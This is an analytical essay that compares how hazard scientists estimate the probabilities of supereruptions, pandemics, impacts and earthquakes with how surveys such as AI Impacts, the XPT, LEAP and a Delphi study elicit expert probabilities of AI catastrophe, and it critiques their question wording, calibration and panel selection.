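M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kg) − 7

Each step up the scale means ten times as much erupted material. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in Indonesia, had a magnitude of about 7. A supereruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means at least a trillion tonnes of material. The largest in the last 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia about 73,000 years ago, had a magnitude of 9.1.

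Estimates of supereruption rates usually start from *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018). It uses a database of 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years, but many more must have gone undetected. If eruptions happened at a steady rate and geologists found them all, the running total would rise in a straight line. In the database it rises much faster towards the present, most obviously for smaller eruptions, whose ash erodes or gets buried. For each size class below magnitude 7.5, Rougier and colleagues judged by eye when the record became practically complete and discarded all earlier eruptions. Most of the remaining eruptions came from the last 2,000 years. For larger eruptions, they kept the full 100,000 years.

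The recorded magnitudes also cluster at whole numbers. One reason is that 163 eruptions had been rated only on an older whole-number scale, so the database listed any of them between 6.0 and 6.9 as 6.0. Another is that volcanologists seem to round to the nearest whole number. Rougier and colleagues therefore grouped the eruptions into bins centred on whole numbers, such as 6.5 to 7.5, so that rounding would move fewer of them into the wrong bin. An earlier team used the same version of the database with bins that started at whole numbers, and estimated a return period of 420 years for magnitude 7. Rougier and colleagues estimated 1,200 years, and they think the choice of bins explains some of the difference.

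They then assumed that eruptions happen independently at a constant average rate, and fitted a smooth curve to the sizes, with an upper limit at magnitude 9.3. The smooth curve lets the better-recorded small eruptions help to determine the rate of large ones. It gave these results:

| Magnitude of at least | Return period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 years | 11 to 17 years |
| 6 | 110 years | 80 to 170 years |
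| 7 | 1,200 years | 680 to 2,100 years |
| 8 | 17,000 years | 5,200 to 48,000 years |

A return period of 17,000 years implies about six supereruptions in the last 100,000 years. But the database held only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, well below the number expected from the curve. Rougier and colleagues think that about eight more in this range have yet to be identified, or fewer if some eruptions in the bin below were larger than recorded. Their model partly accounts for this by treating the count of four as a minimum and allowing for up to two eruptions in the wrong bin.

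An earlier study, from 2004, used 42 eruptions of magnitude 8 or more from the last 36 million years to estimate a return period for supereruptions of between 45,000 and 714,000 years. Rougier and colleagues object that many deposits that old must have disappeared, which would make the return period look too long. They also point out that the period studied includes two episodes of unusually frequent large eruptions, so its average may not reflect the present rate. The older study does have the advantage of counting supereruptions themselves, while the 17,000-year figure relies on smaller eruptions. Rougier and colleagues accept that this would be inappropriate if supereruptions had fundamentally different causes from smaller ones. Their interval doesn't allow for this, so the true uncertainty is probably wider, especially towards longer return periods.

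Antarctic ice offers a partial check, because large eruptions send sulphur into the upper atmosphere and some of it settles on the snow as sulphate. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted the sulphate peaks in a single long ice core. The running total rose at a nearly steady pace over the whole period, which supports the assumption of a constant eruption rate. They matched 75 of the peaks to eruptions of magnitude 7 or more, or one every 2,700 years. That is less than half the rate Rougier and colleagues estimated, and outside their interval. The ice core can't settle which rate is right, because the sulphate that reaches one spot in Antarctica also depends on winds, latitude and how much sulphur the magma contained. But the disagreement is a reason to be wary of treating the 17,000-year figure as a measurement.

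### Four centuries of epidemics

Pandemics have a record of deaths as well as of events, which removes a step from the calculation. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They had death tolls for 182, knew that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and had only dates for the remaining 105. They measured each epidemic by its intensity, the number of deaths per year divided by the world population when it began. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, with about 32 million deaths, had an intensity of 5.7 per thousand per year.

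The share of epidemics that reach at least a given intensity i, in deaths per thousand per year, closely follows this curve:

H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−0.71)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics more intense than 0.001 per thousand, the lowest intensity the curve covers. Setting i to 5.7, the intensity of the 1918 influenza, gives about 0.35%, so roughly one epidemic in 290 is at least that intense. For large values of i, the curve has a heavy tail. It becomes a power law, in which multiplying the intensity by ten always cuts the frequency to about a fifth. The frequency of eruptions falls faster, to about a fourteenth from magnitude 7 to magnitude 8, which is also a tenfold increase in size.

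Marani and colleagues calculated a yearly probability by combining the curve with the number of new epidemics per year, which has varied ninefold over the centuries. Around 1918 there were about three new epidemics a year, and the chance of one at least as intense as the great influenza was 1.1% per year, a return period of 91 years. From 2000 to 2019 there were about 0.7 a year, and the return period was 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489. The return period would fall to 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades because of environmental change.

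The interval of 332 to 489 years is much narrower than the one for supereruptions, but it covers only errors in the historical death tolls. Marani and colleagues got it by randomly raising or lowering each historical intensity by up to 50% and refitting the curve 10,000 times. The interval doesn't cover the possibility that the rate of new epidemics will change, that the curve has the wrong shape, or that modern medicine has made epidemics less deadly. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so they stopped the record at 1945. The 400-year figure therefore combines the recent rate of outbreaks with death rates from a period mostly before antibiotics.

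A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity over two years would have an intensity of 50 deaths per thousand people per year, nearly nine times that of 1918. This is well outside the data, which start at 0.001 per thousand and span just under four powers of ten, so they end below 10 per thousand. Extending the curve to 50 per thousand gives a return period of about 1,900 years. But the curve must eventually bend downwards, because a pure power law gives some probability to epidemics that kill more people than exist, and the data don't show where it bends. The Black Death might have helped locate the bend, but it ended about 250 years before the record starts.

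This record can't be used to estimate the risk from engineered pathogens. How often people release them depends on what laboratories can make and who wants to use it, which has little to do with how often viruses have jumped from animals to humans. Engineered pathogens may also differ in severity, because a natural virus that kills its hosts too quickly may spread less, while someone designing a weapon could try to avoid that limit. Forecasters can use the curve as a baseline for natural pandemics, but they have to add a separate estimate for engineered ones based on expert judgement, much as they do for AI.

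### From the event to the deaths

Starvation after a kilometre-sized asteroid impact might kill far more people than the blast. Nugent and colleagues write that a large impact could affect the whole planet through dust that blocks sunlight, fires on several continents, sulphur dioxide, acid rain and heavy metal poisoning. Enough dust could stop photosynthesis altogether. Researchers can simulate these effects, but they have very little to test the simulations against beyond volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons tests and traces of ancient impacts. Nugent and colleagues add that estimates of deaths often ignore how people would respond, for example by evacuating the area before the impact.

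Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed the asteroid studies in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (2018). He found that they acknowledged major uncertainty about the human consequences but concentrated on the physics and the environment. Many assume a threshold size above which an impact becomes a global catastrophe. Baum considers the threshold deeply uncertain and doubts that one must exist. He also points out that the studies leave out some possibilities, such as a government mistaking an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliating.

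At the rates above, objects over 1 km hit about 50 times as often as objects over 5 km, so raising the threshold for catastrophe from 1 km to 5 km lowers its long-run rate by the same factor. By comparison, published estimates of the average interval between impacts over 1 km differ by only about 15%, from 570,000 to 660,000 years. More precise telescopes won't help much in choosing the threshold, because it depends on how harvests and governments would hold up after an impact.

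An eruption's magnitude is only loosely related to the harm it causes. Magnitude measures the mass of material erupted, but eruptions cool the climate through the sulphur they put into the upper atmosphere. Tambora and the 1257 eruption of Samalas, both in Indonesia, had magnitudes of about 7. In the estimates that Wolff and colleagues use, Tambora released 56 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and Samalas 119 million. A catalogue of magnitudes doesn't show this difference.

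To estimate how many people the cooling would kill, researchers have to judge how far harvests would fall, how much grain would be in storage, whether exporting countries would stop selling it, and whether governments could keep order through several years of hunger. Suppose one expert thinks a supereruption has a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and another thinks 50%. If both use a return period of 17,000 years, their estimates of the annual risk of catastrophe are 1 in 1.7 million and 1 in 34,000, which differ by a factor of 50. The 95% interval for the return period spans only a factor of nine.

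Humanity has survived every eruption and impact for hundreds of thousands of years, which is decent evidence that natural events rarely cause extinction. It is much weaker evidence about how often they cause catastrophes, because a disaster could have killed a tenth of a small prehistoric population without leaving a clear trace. *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (Baum, 2023) adds that the distant past tells us little about how well modern civilisation would cope. The hunter-gatherers who lived through the Toba eruption didn't depend on grain from another continent, but they also had no food stores, weather forecasts or foreign aid. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters most.

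A pandemic's death toll depends on what people did at the time. Marani and colleagues put the intensity of Covid-19 at 0.33 per thousand per year by mid-2021, which corresponds to a return period of 59 years. They also considered modelling that suggested some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without lockdowns and other measures. At eight times the intensity, the return period is 209 years, and the difference comes entirely from an estimate of what would have happened without those measures.

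The rate of asteroid impacts is better established than the rate of supereruptions or pandemics. But published probabilities of *catastrophe* from asteroids or supereruptions depend heavily on expert opinion.

### When hazard scientists have to ask experts

Volcanologists and earthquake engineers often need probabilities they can't get from historical records, and some have spent decades working out how to get them from experts. In July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting for the first time in recorded history. Officials had to decide whom to evacuate and when to let people return. Within weeks, Willy Aspinall, a British hazard scientist, had introduced structured elicitation at the island's new volcano observatory. He used Roger Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their scores on calibration questions.

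The experts were volcanologists from inside and outside the observatory. In the regular assessments that followed, they estimated, for example, the chance that the lava dome would collapse towards an inhabited valley within the next year, or that an explosion would exceed a certain size. They gave ranges as well as best guesses, and Aspinall and his colleagues used the pooled answers to simulate the annual risk of death for people living in different parts of the island.

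The volcano kept erupting for years, so the forecasts could be checked. Geoff Wadge and Aspinall reviewed the assessments made from 1997 to 2011 and found that most of the forecasts they scored did better than a simple baseline. This is encouraging evidence for structured elicitation, but the conditions were favourable. The panel was forecasting an already active volcano covered in instruments, usually no more than a year ahead, and its members could learn from their mistakes. The number of deaths also depended on what people did, which forecasts of the volcano alone couldn't predict. On 25 June 1997, fast-moving clouds of hot gas and ash killed 19 people, some of whom had gone back to tend their crops, in an area that the authorities had already closed.

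Vesuvius is a harder case because it has not erupted since 1944. Neri, Aspinall and colleagues described an elicitation for it in *Developing an Event Tree for probabilistic hazard and risk assessment at Vesuvius* (2008). An event tree divides a disaster into branching steps. Volcanologists estimated the probability of each branch, which covered whether unrest would lead to an eruption, how large the eruption would be and what hazards it would produce. This made the reasoning easier to inspect and let each specialist concentrate on the steps they knew best. Vesuvius has not erupted since the study, so nobody can say whether the probabilities were good.

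In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used panels of experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their estimates differed widely at many sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other sponsors then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to determine how such studies should be done. In 1997 the committee, chaired by Robert Budnitz, concluded that many of the main pitfalls were in the procedure rather than the seismology.

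The SSHAC procedure has four levels, from a small team reviewing the literature to a project that takes several years. At the upper levels, experts first agree on what data they need, then hear from the proponents of rival models, and then present provisional judgements for others to challenge. People who argued for their own model in one workshop must act as impartial evaluators when they assign weights. The aim is to represent the range of views that the wider technical community would hold if it had seen the same evidence. A separate panel of reviewers follows the work from the beginning and can object while there is still time to change it. Unlike the experts on Aspinall's panels, those in a SSHAC study don't normally answer calibration questions. The reviewers check whether the experts considered the evidence properly, not whether their probabilities are accurate.

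The results of SSHAC studies are hard to test against later earthquakes, because nuclear regulators are interested in shaking so strong that a site might experience it only once in 10,000 years, or less often. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its design allowed for, but this didn't test a SSHAC study, because the design was decades old and wasn't based on one.

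Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste store, provided a better test. Because the waste would stay dangerous for so long, engineers had to consider shaking with a probability as low as 1 in 100 million per year. A large expert study finished in 1998 gave ground motions at that probability far beyond any ever recorded, and many seismologists doubted that the rock could physically transmit them. Geologists also found boulders nearby that had balanced precariously for thousands of years and would have toppled in much weaker shaking. The experts' models described ordinary strong earthquakes reasonably well but set no upper limit on the shaking, so they gave absurd results when engineers extended them to such tiny probabilities.

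## What surveys of AI catastrophe have asked and found

Hazard scientists had little part in the main surveys of AI catastrophe, whose organisers came mostly from forecasting research, psychology and AI policy. The surveys have had far more respondents than any volcano panel has members. Their headline figures range from under 1% to over 20%, partly because respondents disagree and partly because the questions describe different events.

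### Polling AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran its third survey of AI researchers in 2023. It invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. The best-known question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

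The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. A headline writer can therefore accurately report either of two quite different numbers from the same survey.

Other respondents saw different wordings, one of which named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The median answer to that version was 10%, higher than for the version that named no cause, even though extinction or disempowerment from losing control can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

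The best-known wording has no deadline, so nobody can convert its 5% into a yearly rate. It also combines extinction with severe disempowerment, which the comparison with asteroids has to keep separate. Two researchers who both expect AI systems to run the world while people live on comfortably could answer 60% and 1% if only the first counts that as severe disempowerment.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, declined an invitation to take the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that the framing of its questions promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many others declined for the same reason, the published median is too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a narrower concern, that unconcerned people started the survey but didn't finish it. If the least concerned 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the second extinction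 question, the true medians would be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%.

The median is so stable because many respondents rounded their answers to exactly 5%. With so many identical answers around the middle, removing a few people barely changes the median. The calculation is convincing for people who dropped out, but it doesn't cover the roughly 17,000 who never replied. They could have been less worried than those who did, or just busier.

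Kestin and Soares put a similar question to an audience at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median was between 40% and 60% before the event and between 60% and 80% after it. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its initial answers are weak evidence of what other people think. A third of the audience raised their probabilities after an hour of arguments, although nothing had happened in that time to make AI more dangerous. None of the ten self-described experts raised their probabilities, and two lowered them.

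O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that surveys asking for probabilities mask how uncertain people are. They instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. This is a good way to find out which harms researchers have in mind, but it doesn't produce a probability that can be compared with that of an asteroid impact. Questions about policy have the same limitation, because one person might favour slowing AI development at a 1% chance of catastrophe and another might oppose it at 20%. For example, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

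### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute took a slower approach in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters gave probabilities for a range of threats to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and others in subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics.

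Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives people a reason to think hard about the question, but it also rewards them for knowing what the group believes, even when the group is wrong.

In the table of median probabilities by 2100, "domain experts" means specialists in that row's hazard, except in the last row, where the term covers all the experts.

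| Cause | Catastrophe: domain experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9.05% | 6% | 1% |

The two groups agreed on natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, where they had a physical record to consult. Both put the chance of extinction from these at about 0.004%. But the specialists' median for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', and their median for engineered pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters'.

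In the domain experts' columns, AI specialists supplied the 12% and nuclear specialists supplied the 8%, so the figures don't show how a single panel ranks the hazards. Specialists may understand their hazard best, or they may have chosen their field because they were unusually worried about it. The superforecasters' columns avoid this problem because the same people answered every row. They thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

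Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often the group expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. For AI, this is 25% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters, so they disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen. For engineered pathogens, it is 33% and about 1%, so they disagree more about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe. A ratio of two medians isn't necessarily any one person's view, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

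Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Among the AI specialists and superforecasters who gave a figure above zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI this century ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. This would be surprising if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' theorem recommends. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about distant dates, because those forecasts couldn't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run, but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. This fits the explanation,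 but it would also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only later.

### Estimates from 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which puts new questions to a standing panel at regular intervals. When it began in 2025, LEAP had about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the definition of catastrophe from the tournament and asked for probabilities under two assumptions about the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe:

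| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk more than twelve times as high by 2030 and five times as high by 2050 and by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI.

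The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same three dates, without assuming any particular speed of progress. The last two figures are close to those in LEAP's rapid scenario. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy specialists, so the comparison doesn't show that AI specialists have become less worried.

A single figure for AI needs a probability for each scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier wave gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. The ninth wave's medians don't cover the middle scenario, but its risk by 2100 presumably lies between 2% and 10%. If it were 2%, the overall probability would be

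0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% = 3.8%

If it were 10%, the overall probability would be 7.8%. The calculation is shaky because it combines answers from different waves, and one reader has argued that the 23% and 28% do not match what the experts were asked. The 10% is the most relevant figure for someone who now thinks rapid progress is more likely than not.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035.

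LEAP's threshold is 50 deaths or a $100 billion loss, while MIT's Delphi study of 272 experts sets its threshold at a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. The shared dollar figure could easily lead readers to treat the two categories as comparable, even though their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can help with weapons, hacking or mass manipulation, or spread by themselves. Competition between AI developers or states came next among the most severe risks, at 16.6%.

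Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) restated this as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". An expert who expected enormous financial losses and no deaths would also have contributed to that figure. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* shows that a total surveillance state would also reach the top level of the study's scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths.

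The scale also has a gap between its second-highest level, which stops at $10 billion in financial losses, and its highest, which starts at $100 billion.

Even assuming people would take practical precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The list includes exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups than for others. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. They aren't independent, because one disaster can fall under several headings. Saeri and colleagues give the example of AI helping to make a bioweapon, which could count both as a dangerous capability and as an attack. Still, a panel that gives every risk on such a varied list more than 5% may be reluctant to use small numbers, such as the very small ones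 needed to estimate asteroid risk.

According to MIT's page on the study, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk-management frameworks and would require action. That seems plainly right for a million deaths, but less obvious for a $100 billion loss, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded.

### How the surveys measure up to hazard practice

The hazard studies described earlier suggest five things to look for in an elicitation: a single defined event, separate estimates for the event and its consequences, a range from each expert, a test on calibration questions, and regular revision. No hazard study does all five perfectly. For instance, the SSHAC studies of earthquakes don't normally test their experts, so it would be unfair to hold AI surveys to a standard that nuclear regulators don't always meet.

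The XPT and LEAP define their outcomes well. Both specify the share of humanity that has to die, the period in which the deaths have to occur and several deadlines. The 2023 researcher survey and the Delphi study don't define a single outcome, so neither belongs in a table of deaths. LEAP is weaker on the cause. It asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", and some forecasters wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated routes other than AI as large risks in their own right. These two groups would probably classify an AI-assisted pandemic differently.

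An episode in June 2026 showed why it helps to write the rules down beforehand. LEAP had asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both. People might reasonably have preferred a broader question, but they can see how the institute reached its answer.

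None of the surveys fully separates the hazard event from its consequences. The XPT asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, and LEAP asks its experts to suppose slow or rapid progress. These conditions are useful, and many hazard panels have nothing like them. But they describe circumstances before the hazard event, so the answers don't show how likely participants think it is that AI escapes control, or how many people they think would die if it did.

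LEAP's written rationales show disagreements that a single probability can conceal. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before any catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity, and others doubted it. Suppose one expert sees a 50% chance of a serious loss of control over AI this century and a 10% chance that it would become a catastrophe. Another sees a 5% chance of losing control but is certain that catastrophe would follow. Both would put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. If AI systems did escape control in 2040, the first expert would raise that estimate to 10%, and the second would raise it to 100%. Asking experts for both probabilities would reveal this difference in advance.

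The classical model asks experts for a low, a middle and a high value of some quantity, such as the speed at which a lava dome grows. These ranges don't transfer neatly to a yes-or-no event, because a single probability already expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen. But it doesn't show how easily an expert's estimate would change. For example, one expert might think there is a 3-in-4 chance that AI is easy to control, with almost no risk, and a 1-in-4 chance that it is hard to control, with a 20% risk. Their overall estimate would be about 5%. Another expert might put the risk at 5% in either case. If both learned that AI is hard to control, only the first would raise their estimate to 20%.

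LEAP asks for something like a range when the answer is a date or an amount. For example, the median expert put the chance of a government restriction at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. In the Delphi study, each expert spread probability across five levels of severity, which is better than a single best guess at the severity. Neither study gives a range for the probability of catastrophe. The Delphi study's highest figure has a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but this only describes how far the panel's mean might have moved with a different sample of similar experts. Surveying ten thousand more of them would make the interval very narrow, even if none of them were any better at predicting AI catastrophes.

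The surveys are weakest on calibration. Participants in the 2023 survey qualified by publishing research on AI, which is good evidence that they understand AI but not that events they give a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. The XPT's superforecasters had earned their title through accuracy on short-range questions, and the tournament included some questions that organisers could soon check. LEAP includes such questions too. Its median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses to the FBI of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. But the published medians for catastrophe count every expert equally, however accurate that expert's other forecasts were. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

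The surveys have strengths that most hazard panels lack. One unusual expert can shift the result of a volcano panel, which might have a dozen members, but not the result of a survey with 2,778 respondents. A sample that large let AI Impacts compare answers to several wordings and detect the strange effect of naming loss of control. The XPT and LEAP also collected written reasons from forecasters who disagreed strongly. SSHAC studies document their reasoning at great length too, but few of them have specialists and skilled generalists argue for months and then publish what each side still believed.

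Even good AI surveys seldom show a rough historical rate next to the answers. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, included one when estimating the chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people within ten years. Six forecasters gave answers from 10% to 30%, and the combined figure was 22%. The group counted four such pandemics in the past century, which implies a 33.5% chance per decade. With the individual answers beside the historical rate, readers can see that all six forecasters gave a lower figure and can ask them why. AI catastrophe has no historical rate, but people estimating its probability could also answer a question about pandemics.

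Repeating a survey is useful if the answers respond to what has happened since the last one. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment stayed at 5%. Perhaps the researchers thought that an earlier arrival wouldn't make AI more dangerous, although LEAP's experts think rapid progress does. Or perhaps many people write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The surveys don't show which explanation is right, because most of the respondents were different each time.

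LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it might be able to track whether an individual expert's probability of catastrophe changes after a surprising advance or a serious accident.

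## Choosing the panel and asking for small probabilities

Elicited probabilities depend on who answers as well as on the question. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists' median for extinction by AI was eight times the superforecasters', so inviting more people from one group could have moved the overall median a long way. The answer format can matter even more. In a survey of the public, the median fell by a factor of more than half a million when people saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

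### One panel or several

Organisers could ask specialists only about their own hazard, so that volcanologists estimate the risk from supereruptions and AI researchers the risk from AI. Each answer would come from people who know the evidence, but the groups might use numbers differently. A volcanologist who works with a return period of 17,000 years is used to annual probabilities of 0.006%, while an AI researcher may rarely have had to give a probability below 1%.

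The groups may also differ in how pessimistic they are about everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Some participants may just be too gloomy or too cheerful, or they may have a considered view about how fragile the world is, which ought to affect all their estimates. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thinks the data can't distinguish between these explanations, as he says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

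If a single mixed panel estimates every hazard, each member's habits affect all the estimates, so they distort the comparison less than they would with a separate panel for each hazard. However, most members know little about most of the hazards. They can look up the rate of asteroid impacts, but not the chance that AI escapes control.

Specialists may not be better at estimating probabilities, even in their own field. The economist Matt Clancy finds little evidence on this in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In one study he cites, superforecasters gave better ranges than academics for the effects of development projects two to nine years later. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk, partly because the tournament participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give low estimates. That is a weak reason, since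 the whole group may be wrong.

Superforecasters also earned their record on a different kind of question. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the research programme behind superforecasting was designed to help intelligence analysts and required questions that would resolve quickly. It was never meant to estimate the chances of extreme events. Karger adds that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that the two groups in the tournament have since been about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

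The best arrangement is probably to ask everyone about every hazard and to ask specialists more detailed questions about their own. Suppose the answers for the chance of a catastrophe this century come out like this:

| Group | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 12% | 6% |
| Pandemic specialists | 3% | 1.5% |

Both groups think AI is twice as dangerous as pandemics. If each group had answered only for its own hazard, the published figures would be 12% for AI and 1.5% for pandemics, and AI would look eight times as dangerous. Asking both groups about both hazards doesn't show whose numbers are closer to the truth, but it prevents a difference between the groups from being mistaken for a difference between the hazards.

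### Who accepts the invitation

The tournament's organisers recruited experts through universities, companies, think tanks and their professional contacts. They also posted an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a reader's comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023).

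The figures show that the experts weren't a typical sample of people who work on AI, pathogens or nuclear weapons, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. Going to a meetup doesn't make anyone wrong about AI, since people may go because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing.

Differences in willingness to take part can change a panel a great deal. In a field of 1,000 specialists, 200 might be very worried about AI and 800 not. If 40% of the worried specialists and 10% of the others accept an invitation, the panel will have 80 of each, so very worried people will be half of the panel but a fifth of the field. If all the worried specialists would answer 20% and all the others 1%, the median for the field is 1%. The panel's median is 10.5%, which is midway between the two groups' answers and is not an estimate that anyone in the field holds.

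Self-selection can also happen when people drop out. Readers of the institute's announcement noted a dropout rate of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One suggested that spending four months debating catastrophe with strangers is an unusual choice for an expert with a demanding job, so those who do it may be unusually open to strange ideas. Superforecasters already took part in such tournaments as a hobby. Karger thinks the dropouts were a serious problem for measuring how far the debates changed people's minds, but he is less worried about the overall medians, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts. That eases the concern about people who left midway, but not about experts who never applied.

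For its later project on AI disagreements, the institute chose its panel even more deliberately, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. It looked for the worried ones through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. This is a sensible way to find able representatives of two opposing views, but the panel's makeup doesn't show how common either view is. Surveying people at a meeting creates a similar problem. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out that AI ethicists are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

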